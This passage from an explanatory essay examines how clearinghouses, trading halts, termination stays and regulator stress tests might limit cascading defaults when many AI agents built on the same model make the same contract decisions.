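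If the 100 sellers had cleared their contracts through a clearinghouse, each would pay $3 a unit when the price rose from $10 to $13 and another $7 when it reached $20. A seller that then breached would already have paid for the buyer's loss from the price increase. This almost completely solves the problem of low or late damages, since nobody has to sue.

If a member fails, the clearing house normally draws first on that member's margin and contribution to a shared default fund, then on some of the clearing house's own capital, and then on the other members' contributions. International standards require the clearing houses with the most complex or far-reaching business to hold enough resources to survive the failure of their two largest members. But the fund would cover a hundred small sellers failing together only if whoever set its size had treated them as a single large member, which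 would require knowing which agents make the same decisions.

In 2018 a single Norwegian power trader's default at Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm used up €107 million of the other members' money. Margin can also cause defaults, because a sound company may be unable to find cash by the next morning. In September 2022, as European power prices soared, Finland and Switzerland arranged emergency credit for the energy companies Fortum and Axpo, which faced large demands for collateral. If 100 sellers had to find $10 a unit for margin in the same week, the requirement might cause some that meant to perform to default.

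Clearing could suit wheat, gas or standard grades of metal, which have daily prices and many traders. It would work very poorly for a motor built to one customer's design, because there is no daily price from which to calculate margin, and if the maker fails, the clearing house cannot buy the same motor elsewhere. A trading platform for such goods could still hold deposits and run a pooled compensation fund, but these would only pay buyers some money, not supply the motors.

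### Trading halts

Exchanges also stop trading when prices move too fast. On American stock exchanges, trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 percent. A 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. A pause gives buyers time to return, as they did after a five-second pause in the flash crash.

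Traders who expect a trading halt may rush to trade before it begins. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they ended trading early on two of the first four days. Many observers blamed the early closes on investors rushing to sell before the next halt. Agents built on the same model could all calculate the same moment to exit before a halt.

In March 2022, after the price of nickel more than doubled to over $100,000 a tonne, the London Metal Exchange stopped nickel trading and cancelled about $12 billion of that morning's trades. The exchange said that several members would otherwise have defaulted. Cancelling the trades may have prevented a cascade of defaults, but traders who had sold at the high prices lost contracts they had expected to keep. Two of them sued, and English courts upheld the exchange's decision.

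In a supply market, a useful halt would block cancellations but leave purchases open. A platform could refuse notices of breach for 48 hours after a price jump, while buyers checked how many substitutes were available. The platform could not force a factory to keep working during that time, so the halt would need to include a duty to keep production ready.

### Stays on termination

A bank's trading partners usually have the right to end their contracts if the bank fails. When Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, its partners ended most of its roughly 900,000 derivative contracts within weeks. Each was protecting itself, but together they left less for other creditors and had to replace their lost positions in a falling market.

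Governments responded with short stays on ending contracts. If American authorities take over a large failing financial firm under the procedure created in 2010, its counterparties cannot use the failure as grounds to end their contracts until 5 p.m. on the next business day. The authorities use that time to move the contracts to a healthy firm. The European Union has a similar rule that runs until midnight. Because a foreign court might not respect a stay, the largest banks have also written stays into their contracts through a standard protocol.

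Everyone must still pay and deliver during the stay. If the failing bank misses a payment, its partners can generally still act on that. The stay therefore stops a rush to exit contracts that the other side is still performing, but it would not stop 100 sellers from breaching when their costs rise.

A stay on cancellation could also help further down the chain. Once a manufacturer has lost its parts, its remaining suppliers may all cancel because their agents predict insolvency, and those cancellations make insolvency certain. Existing law partly addresses this. American bankruptcy law generally prevents a partner from ending an unfinished contract just because the other side is bankrupt, and since 2020 British law has stopped most suppliers from doing so when a customer enters certain insolvency procedures. But both rules take effect only once a formal procedure begins. Agents that watch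 for early signs of trouble would probably cancel before then, so a supply contract would need its own stay that starts earlier.

### What financial authorities have proposed

Financial authorities have started to treat dependence on the same AI models as a risk to the whole financial system. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models or data might take similar positions and make a shock worse, and that a flaw in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, set out indicators that authorities could use to monitor AI adoption, including reliance on a few suppliers, and noted large gaps in the data.

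These plans are mostly for monitoring the problem. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for waiting too long and called for AI-specific stress tests. Such tests could expose correlated decisions that no single firm can see, if the regulator gives every firm's agents the same shock and adds up their responses. Testing each firm separately would miss the shortage, as each of the 100 agents misses it.

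No authority has comparable powers over the makers of motors or valves. A manufacturer with 40 suppliers could run a smaller test itself by asking them which models and instructions they use, then seeing how copies of those agents respond to the same hypothetical price jump. The suppliers may refuse to disclose their instructions, and even if they agreed, the manufacturer would not know how many other buyers depended on the same spare capacity.
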